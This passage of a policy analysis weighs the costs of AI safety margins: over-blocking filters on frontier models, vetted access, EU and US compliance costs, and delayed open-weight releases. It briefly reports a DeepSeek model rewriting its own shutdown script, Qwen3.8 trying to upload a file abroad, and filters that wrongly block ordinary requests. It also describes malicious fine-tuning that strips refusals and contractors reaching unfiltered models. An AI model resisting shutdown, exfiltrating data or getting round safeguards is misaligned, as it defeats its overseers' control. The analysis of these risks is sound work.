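The obvious solution is to test the model without its safeguards. Developers do this with versions they have trained to refuse less, but outsiders usually get only the filtered product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the filters have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. A score with filters on describes the public product, but a capability threshold should be compared with the score with filters off, since an attacker may get around the filters or steal the model. Only the developer and the testers it gives access to can produce that score.

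Anthropic also accidentally tested what happens without its weapons filters, which were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. After Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate attempts to test its models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

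This is reassuring about the contractors but says little about the models. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would try to make a biological weapon if given the chance. A group of 50,000 would then contain half such a person on average, and there would be a 61% chance that it contained none. A clean record was the likely outcome however capable the models were. (Anthropic itself became more worried. It raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because its earlier report had overlooked these platforms.)

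Imposing a precautionary restriction is much easier than finding the evidence to lift it. No developer has admitted to over-inclusion, but this is weak evidence against it, because developers rarely collect the evidence that would lead to such an admission.

### What the filters cost users

The filters burden users while the question about the model stays open. A filter has its own margin, separate from the capability margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a filter blocks a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead.

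At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block was lower. But the average doesn't show how unevenly the blocks affected users. While a novelist might never notice the filters, a biologist could hardly use the model for work, because Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked.

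Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, was among the users who reported being switched to a weaker model, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Some users said the switch came on their first message.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the filters reduced Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. If the testers counted every blocked question as wrong, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions.

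The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, which tests longer practical tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled, the weaker model passed 17.6% of those it took over, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. If the user has the fallback switched on, a wrongly blocked request still gets an answer, so the loss is the difference in performance between the two models.

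In August, Anthropic retrained its biology filter, and the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If that is correct, Anthropic now considers acceptable about 85% of the biology requests that the original filter blocked.

The change resembles the "better test" in the worked example more than a decision to accept more risk. Anthropic wrote more detailed rules for what counts as harmless biology and trained the filter on new data, so it could separate the two groups of requests more accurately. This took about two months from launch. The September update also reduced interventions in cybersecurity, by roughly 60% per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then, some customers had begun to look for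 alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

All of these rates describe the filters as they were when tested, since a developer can retune a filter at any time without changing the model. The pseudonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* includes this caveat about its own results.

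The August update helped professional biologists much less than it helped people asking about their lab results. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company also charges users for requests that its biology filter blocks before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says biology is one of the categories in which its filters make the fewest mistakes.

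OpenAI also expected its safeguards for Astra to interfere with legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. When its monitor detects a possibly unauthorised action, it can pause the task until the user reviews it. For developers using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead. OpenAI did not say how often it expected this to happen.

The filters and monitors also use computing power. Anthropic described the overhead of its original weapons filters as "moderate". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra's actions whenever it uses tools has a "significant compute cost". Neither announcement gives a figure. Safeguards also take staff time. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch by moving people from other teams.

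Whether the restrictions were justified depends on what would have happened without them. If the alternative was an unfiltered release, every wrongly blocked request was a loss. Anthropic says it would otherwise have held the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filters. In that case, biologists lost little, because they would have had to wait anyway, and everyone else got the model sooner.

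### Vetted access

Both companies have responded to the complaints by removing some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. According to Anthropic's February risk report, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the biology filters, while a few hundred other users had exemptions. More than nine in ten of the exemptions outside government were therefore reserved for one company, though it may not have used them all. US government users with security clearance could use a separate version without the filters.

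Anthropic vets these users manually. Since November 2025, it has reviewed large organisations' security as a whole but granted access only to the employees who need it. Its account does not include the number of applicants or their waiting times, so it is hard to estimate how much the restrictions hindered people outside the programme. The later Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals in the field several Claude models with looser biology filters.

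In cybersecurity, developers have given small groups access first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a limited number of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking functions and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. An independent security researcher with a legitimate project may therefore have to wait longer for access than larger organisations.

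A question about growing a virus looks the same whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist, so a filter applied only to the question can't separate them. Vetting helps because it shows who is asking, which can reduce both refusals of legitimate users and answers to dangerous ones.

Restricting access to a model works only if the checks on who gets access are sound. According to The Next Web, many of the outside firms that screened Anthropic's contractors could not have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview with no biology filters.

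## What does compliance cost when the model would never cross the line?

A developer pays for compliance whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. If the model is harmless, the whole bill is a cost of over-inclusion. Published estimates range from a few hundred hours of staff time a year to more than €1 million per model, largely because they cover different duties. None of the sources compares its estimate with what a frontier developer spent.

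### What the rules require

The EU places its heaviest duties on developers of models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Under the Code of Practice, as Prović (2025) explains in *From Code to Compliance*, these developers must write a safety framework that defines risk thresholds in advance, test the model at set points during development, reduce the risks they find, and protect unreleased parameters from theft. They must also report on each model to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, and in some circumstances bring in outside evaluators. Most open-source models are exempt from the EU's basic documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if they pose systemic risk. The developer of a harmless open-source model above the threshold therefore takes on both sets of duties.

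These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market or fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests as less simple than their title suggests. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, the EU's simplification package, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement of the model rules.

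California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York law does not cover companies that only build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

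The table sorts the main duties by when the cost arises. The state columns show what a large developer has to do.

| Cost arises | EU systemic-risk rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Safety framework; assigning responsibility for risk | Published safety framework; whistleblower protections | Published safety framework; registration, renewed every two years |
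| For each model | Evaluations, safeguards, documentation, report to the AI Office | Transparency report with risk assessments | Transparency report with risk assessments |
| Every year | Framework updates, security, replies to the AI Office | Framework updates | Framework review, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, a share of the regulator's costs |
| After an incident | Report, with a deadline that depends on severity | Report, with a deadline that depends on severity | Report within 72 hours |

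A smaller developer above 10²⁶ has much less to do in New York. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, it must report serious safety incidents and publish a short notice for each model, with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A system card (the technical report many developers already publish with a new model) satisfies the publication duty if it contains this information, so the extra cost may be close to zero.

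The regulator's fee is harder to predict because New York will divide the running costs of its new AI office among the large developers, and the act sets no limit on those costs. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would owe $500,000, possibly more than it spent on the paperwork. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office had opened registration by mid-November.

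Among the states, Illinois may be the most expensive to comply with. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that Illinois requires outside evaluation of models, which California and New York leave optional. But it finds that all the rules require developers to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. A developer can reuse much of its work in several places, so adding up separate estimates for each law would count some of that work twice.

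A wider margin therefore costs less when it covers another model from a company that already has a framework than when it covers a company for the first time.

### The Future Society's estimate

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, is an early estimate of the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version of the model rules then under negotiation. It counts only work that developers were not already doing. The final act contains different duties, so the figures are only a rough guide to current costs.

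Internal evaluation of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would cost €362,500. This covers five extra staff for three months. Three are legal or operations officers paid €200,000 a year each, and two are specialist testers paid €424,906 a year each, the highest salary The Future Society found in job advertisements. The estimate assumes that the work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute.

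External evaluation adds €101,162. The inputs imply about €92,000 per attempt, which covers ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, a flat €30,000 for support, and the developer's own staff time. The Future Society assumes that 10% of models fail and need a second attempt. For a model of 10²⁶ operations, it assumes a three-month evaluation and a 90% failure rate, which makes external evaluation four times as expensive.

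Documentation and quality management add €360,000 at every size. This figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated the cost of these tasks for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. The Future Society reasoned that general-purpose models are more complex but that Article 28b was less demanding, and assumed these differences cancel out.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
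|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €823,662 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | about €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | about €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1,414,243 | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible, but they shrink only as a share of investment. From 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, compliance costs rise by 72% while the assumed investment rises 33-fold.

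Hardware accounts for €1.94 billion of the €1.99 billion investment at 10²⁶. The Future Society argues that leading developers often have to buy their chips because cloud companies cannot supply enough of them at once, but it still counts the full price of the chips toward one model, even though they can later train others. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of training a 10²⁶ model in 2023 at roughly $100 million. The same compliance bill is about 1.5% of that, some twenty times the published share.

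The Future Society assumes that every developer spends €41.4 million a year on labour, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this is about two-thirds of the assumed investment, more than the share for chips. Few small laboratories have a payroll anywhere near that size.

Suppose a developer rents its chips and spends €5 million in total. The same €823,662 compliance bill would be about 16% of its spending. The Future Society notes that San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times those in the EU. If the developer pays its own staff half the San Francisco rate, the bill falls to about €624,000, or 12%. A 10²⁴ FLOP model is below the EU's current threshold, so this developer would face the bill only if the EU lowered the threshold or designated the model individually. The example still shows that the 1.34% figure is specific to a company with OpenAI's payroll.

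The Future Society favoured stricter rules and recommended them for models at 10²⁴ "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. Its cost assumptions don't seem biased towards a low figure, since it used high salaries and expected many failed evaluations. However, its choice of denominator favours regulation. On its own figures, the compliance cost at 10²⁴ equals 2% of the developer's annual wages. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on all regulatory tasks (the match with The Future Society's 1.34% is a coincidence).

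The estimate is probably too high in one respect. A quality management system belongs to the company more than to any one model, but The Future Society counts its full cost of €330,000 for every model. Without that cost, compliance for a second 10²⁴ model from the same developer would cost about €494,000.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 53 models will fall in the tenfold margin between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026. If all 53 were harmless and evaluation and paperwork cost €981,000 for each, over-inclusion would cost developers about €52 million. That is an upper estimate on The Future Society's assumptions, because some of the models may be dangerous and some share a developer.

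### Estimates from officials and critics

Critics of regulation do not always estimate higher costs. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year. In a separate estimate for a different bill, one of the models assumed wages of $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, the first year under RAISE would cost between $160,000 and $700,000. Even the higher figure is only 0.14% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

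A critic's estimate for New York is lower than a supporter's estimate for the EU. The Future Society estimated the cost of months of additional testing, while the New York law mostly requires a developer to write down, publish and follow its own procedures. Rinehart's exercise also dates from June 2025, before the final amendments. That may partly explain why AEI now accepts this kind of rule. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so fast.

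The closest official estimate of compliance time for frontier developers comes from a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies and to cover between zero and 15 of them. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With only five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

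Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, estimated that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At $250 an hour, that is about 2,300 to 3,300 hours, or seven to ten times the 333-hour figure. Wan's company does not develop frontier models, so this is also an outsider's guess.

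AEI's best-known comparison concerns a different law. California proposed that businesses handling sensitive personal data assess the risks to privacy, and the state's economists estimated that the first assessment would take 120 hours. Rinehart asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the time. Claude's and Grok's estimates ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's from 90 to 250. For later years, all three models' estimates exceeded the official 18 to 36 hours. Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs.

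The official figure of $6,768 is of little use for estimating compliance costs in frontier AI because it covers only an ordinary business documenting how it uses personal data, at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. It doesn't include dangerous-capability tests or specialist testers, who would earn about €210 an hour based on The Future Society's salary figure.

The language models' figure is for the same privacy assessment, so it has the same problem. It also has a weaker basis than the figure from California's economists, who talked to people in the industry. The models had no records of hours worked, and nobody could check their answers because the rule was new. Rinehart concedes that all the estimates are "heroic" and offers the models' figures only as a rough check.

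Rinehart's results don't support multiplying official estimates for frontier AI by three to five. For the federal reporting rule, the official estimate was 333 hours, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The ratios to the official figure run from 0.8 to 3.4, so there is no stable correction even within this one exercise.

Official estimates have a poor record. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found that agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement. But the errors went in both directions. One agency underestimated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million, and another overestimated it by more than 12 million hours.

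Legislative fiscal analyses instead measure the cost to government. For AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, the state's analysis included $42 million in one-off costs and $24 million a year for the University of California's health system alone. Rinehart estimated that compliance would cost each private firm between $620,000 and $8.3 million over ten years, and suggested that the total for the economy could reach trillions of dollars. That total is large mainly because it counts so many businesses, and Rinehart acknowledges that the method overstates how many the bill would affect. The bill defined automated decisions so broadly that one state agency thought it might cover Excel workbooks, while frontier rules cover dozens of models.

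### What the estimates leave out

These figures leave out the most expensive tests. The Future Society's budget for external evaluation covers ten days of expert time per attempt at 10²⁴ and thirty at 10²⁶. A human uplift trial needs far more. In a hypothetical trial, 60 participants each work for two days at $1,000 a day, and experts spend 20 days grading their plans at $3,000 a day. This costs $180,000 before the developer pays its own staff or prepares an unfiltered version of the model. Actual prices are hard to find, and Anthropic does not say what its own trials cost.

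Harmless models that score just below the threshold cost the most to clear. A small trial may be enough to show that a weak model is far from the red line, but a model close to it needs a larger trial to narrow the confidence interval. In the example above, recruiting four times as many participants would raise the payments to them from $120,000 to $480,000. A wider margin brings in weaker models, but a developer that wants to show its model is below the *trigger* then has to test precisely at a lower level of ability, where trials may not have been run before.

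The estimates also focus on what O'Keefe and Frazier call administrative costs, such as paperwork. Substantive costs, which come from changing the product, can be much larger. They report that quality-control rules have raised the price of steel for a nuclear plant by an estimated 41%. For AI, substantive costs would come from stronger security and the filters whose burden on users the previous section described. A harmless model may need few of these safeguards if its developer can show that it is harmless, but under a "cannot rule out" standard it may need all of them.

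The Future Society's estimate also leaves out the cost of delay. It counts the salaries of people who spend three months on internal evaluation, but not the revenue the developer loses if the release has to wait for them to finish. If a model would earn €2 million a month, a two-week delay would lose the developer more than the estimate's €823,662 total. Developers can avoid much of this loss by testing during training, though a final check on the finished model still takes time.

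### Ways to lower the bill for harmless models

Legislators could reduce over-inclusion by moving the threshold. Prović points out that the drafters of the EU's Code meant its strictest chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, while the threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered about 33 models in July 2025. One figure counts providers and the other counts models, and a provider can have several models, but the gap suggests that the rule covered more than its drafters intended. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

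Until it does, the AI Act lets individual providers seek an exception for their models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold. It may then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, despite meeting the threshold, because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

This right is worth less than it seems, because a provider needs evidence of low risk and will probably have to run the same internal evaluations to produce that evidence. The Future Society's figures for a 10²⁵ model attribute €483,000 of the €981,000 bill to those evaluations, so a successful challenge would save at most about half. No provider appears to have publicly announced a successful challenge by December 2026.

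The Code of Practice offers a smaller concession, which lets developers skip the independent external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This would save about €138,000, or 14% of the 10²⁵ bill. The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference between the two that could add risk. To qualify, developers need detailed knowledge of the reference model, which most have only for their own models.

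Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has used this provision, because developers send their model reports to the AI Office and do not have to publish them in full.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a third approach, an *automatability trigger*, under which a duty begins only when AI can do most of the compliance work. They generally disagree about AI regulation, and the proposal is meant to appeal to both sides. In their sample wording, a law on exporting dangerous model weights takes effect one month after the US commerce secretary finds that an automated system can decide which models the law covers. The system must have false-positive and false-negative rates of no more than 1%, and an evaluation must cost no more than $10,000. That limit is about 2% of what The Future Society budgets for internal and external evaluation at 10²⁴.

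If such a system existed, it would nearly eliminate over-inclusion, wrongly catching only about one of the 95 safe models in the earlier worked example. But keeping both error rates at 1% requires a d of about 4.7, and the test in that example had a d of 2. Proving that a system is this accurate would also be very hard. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss, and far fewer than that exist. A law with this wording might therefore never take effect, even if the paperwork became very cheap.

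A trigger based only on cost would be easier to meet. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the routine compliance work, including running benchmarks, searching for weaknesses in other models, filing reports and tracking changes in the law. Some developers already automate part of their adversarial testing. Other costs would remain, because AI agents cannot guard a data centre or shorten a mandatory waiting period, and a human uplift trial needs human participants.

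The proposal would keep compliance costs low for harmless models, but it risks under-inclusion. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the duty will start too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools that automate compliance. They presented the idea as new in January 2026 and left the detailed drafting to later work. The EU's model rules and the California and New York laws have no such trigger and start on fixed dates.

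## What is lost when open weights are delayed or withheld?

When a closed model falls within the safety margin, the developer can usually add filters, monitor use and release the model anyway. These safeguards do not work for open weights, because users can run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. The developer can only withhold the weights, release them in stages, or remove the dangerous ability before release.

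Wrongly restricting an open-weight model does more harm than wrongly restricting a closed one, because it can keep the model from everyone who wanted to run it. The wider margins that Raman and colleagues recommend for open weights also make such mistakes more common.

Anyone who downloads a model gets the version without filters. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

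### The gpt-oss delay

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests, noting that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked for the worst that anyone could do with its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and a seven-figure computing budget, who could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

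They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a terminal and a web browser that blocked pages containing solutions.

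The comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It roughly matched o3 on a set of tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. No version of the model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods of elicitation added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

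According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

A capability margin is a guess at how much capability further elicitation would add, and this study partly replaced that guess with a measurement. In cybersecurity the gain was small, so a wide allowance for fine-tuning would have been mostly excess. The gain was probably small because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools. Most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The gain was larger in biology, partly because the fine-tuned model no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts.

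The measurement is still not an upper limit on what the model could do, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But taking three weeks to clear a model loses little compared with withholding it because nobody has tested the worst case. Few open-weight developers could run such a test as easily, since the study relied on OpenAI's own training systems.

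### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make anything possible that other open models did not. Wallace and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally scored higher than all three, but they had not been fine-tuned in the same way, so the comparison overstated what gpt-oss would add. OpenAI judged the marginal risk to be small.

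Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, made marginal risk the main test for Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models released in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models on all of the company's own tests, which covered weapons and hacking, harmful requests in general, and harmful prompts in 17 languages using text, images and audio. The company also fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

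The assessment of Inkling concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk. It did not rely on equal scores alone, but also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing danger easier to exploit.

A fixed threshold with a wide margin might have covered Inkling, and users would then have lost the model while attackers would still have had equally capable ones. The main attraction of a release test based on marginal risk is that it avoids this kind of over-inclusion.

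The weakness is that small increases can add up over many releases. Suppose a rule permits any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher, although no single release added more than 3. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. A developer that follows their advice needs a fixed red line and must again decide how far below it to stop.

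### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that combines both approaches. The policy requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. Staff assign each planned release to a tier in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The tier depends on ability in each area, not on an overall benchmark ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

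| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Comparison with red lines, strict safeguards, tests without filters, committee approval; staged release to be considered |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

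According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a Chinese news report, DeepSeek staff must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and what the release adds both on its own and cumulatively. Recording the cumulative effect partly addresses the problem that releases that each add little can together add a lot. The approving committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

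DeepSeek uses relative tiers to decide how closely to examine a model, and absolute red lines to decide whether the weights can be released. It took the red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by the setting in which someone uses the model, the source of the threat and the ability the model provides. Separating the two seems sensible, because a mistaken L2 rating leads only to an analysis and a committee meeting, unless the committee then refuses release.

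But most of DeepSeek's flagships will reach L2, because any new model that sets a record among open models in even one area does so. If a flagship had a 30% chance of matching the best open model in each of the four areas, and those chances were independent, it would have a 76% chance of reaching L2 in at least one. That figure would be lower to the extent that the abilities rise together, but 30% is probably too low for a leading open developer.

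Whether a model falls in L3 depends on what DeepSeek can measure. If DeepSeek compares its own unfiltered weights with a rival model that it can test only through filters, the frontier will look lower than it is, and DeepSeek will place models in L3 that belong in L2.

The width of the required margin is unknown. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not committed to publishing its full analyses. The experts also look at more than capability, as DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether a withheld model had been close to a red line.

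It is unclear whether the policy still stands. The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies that users had saved. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal or restored the document by 5 December. ChinaTechNews described the policy after the document was removed but did not mention the removal.

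### Other weights that stayed closed

Meta was once the best-known champion of open models, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest one, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. It cited "novel safety concerns", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The same article describes a consensus forming among American companies on "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". OpenAI fitted this pattern when it released the open gpt-oss two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5.

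Alibaba followed a similar course in November 2026. It kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max closed, though it had opened those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Less than three weeks later, it released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Both companies have commercial reasons to charge for their best models, and neither has cited a threshold that its withheld model reached, so their decisions can't simply be counted as costs of safety margins. If Alibaba would have withheld Qwen4-Max's weights anyway, a narrower margin would not have given users access to them.

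### What users lose

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, estimates how much money users could save by switching to open models. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, although they cost six times as much as open models on average and performed only modestly better. If users had switched from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and better, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Across the whole market, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

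That figure is what users could have saved with open models they already had but chose not to use, so it does not measure the cost of withholding weights. The amount they did save is more relevant. On Nagle and Yue's averages, total spending would have been a fifth higher if the 20% of tokens handled by open models had been charged at closed-model prices. Their estimates imply a market of up to about $35 billion, so existing open models were saving users up to about $7 billion a year.

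Even this estimate is for the value of having open models at all, and delaying one model takes away only a small part of that value. Closed models also perform somewhat better, so some of the price gap pays for quality and the estimate is too high in that respect. But OpenRouter's data leave out people who run models on their own machines, who have the most to lose when weights stay closed, and this omission makes the estimate too low.

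When a developer withholds a model's weights, other companies can't compete to host it, so users have less protection if the developer later raises the price. A withheld model can still be cheap. Alibaba, for example, charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, according to Stan.

Another common measure is the number of derivative models. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. These counts show that people use the freedom to modify, but a model adapted for a hospital counts the same as one that nobody ever ran. The counts also reflect the use of open models in general, rather than the loss from delaying a new one. During a six-month delay, developers would keep adapting older models and lose only the new model's improvement over them.

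A delay may do more damage to safety research, which has no market price. Outsiders who have the weights can test a model by fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI did, running it without filters, or searching it for hidden flaws, all without the developer's permission. Without the weights, they can still study older open models, but a flaw that appears only in the new one may go unnoticed for longer. Hosted access lets them test the new model's behaviour but not examine its internal workings.

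Some users cannot send their data to anyone else. AI Frontiers points out that a closed provider can only promise confidentiality, whereas someone who runs the model locally need not rely on a promise. ChinaTechNews expects that if DeepSeek withholds its strongest weights, local users abroad will have to depend on earlier or lower-risk releases. During a delay, these users lose the difference in capability between the new model and the last one they could download.

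Running a model locally does not guarantee privacy either. Cohere, a rival developer, found in a test that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). A careful user would also have to block the model's internet access.

### A six-month delay, worked through

Suppose users would spend $50 million over six months running a new open model, and the same work on a closed model would cost six times as much, or $300 million. If the developer delayed the weights by six months and every user moved to the closed model, they would pay an extra $250 million.

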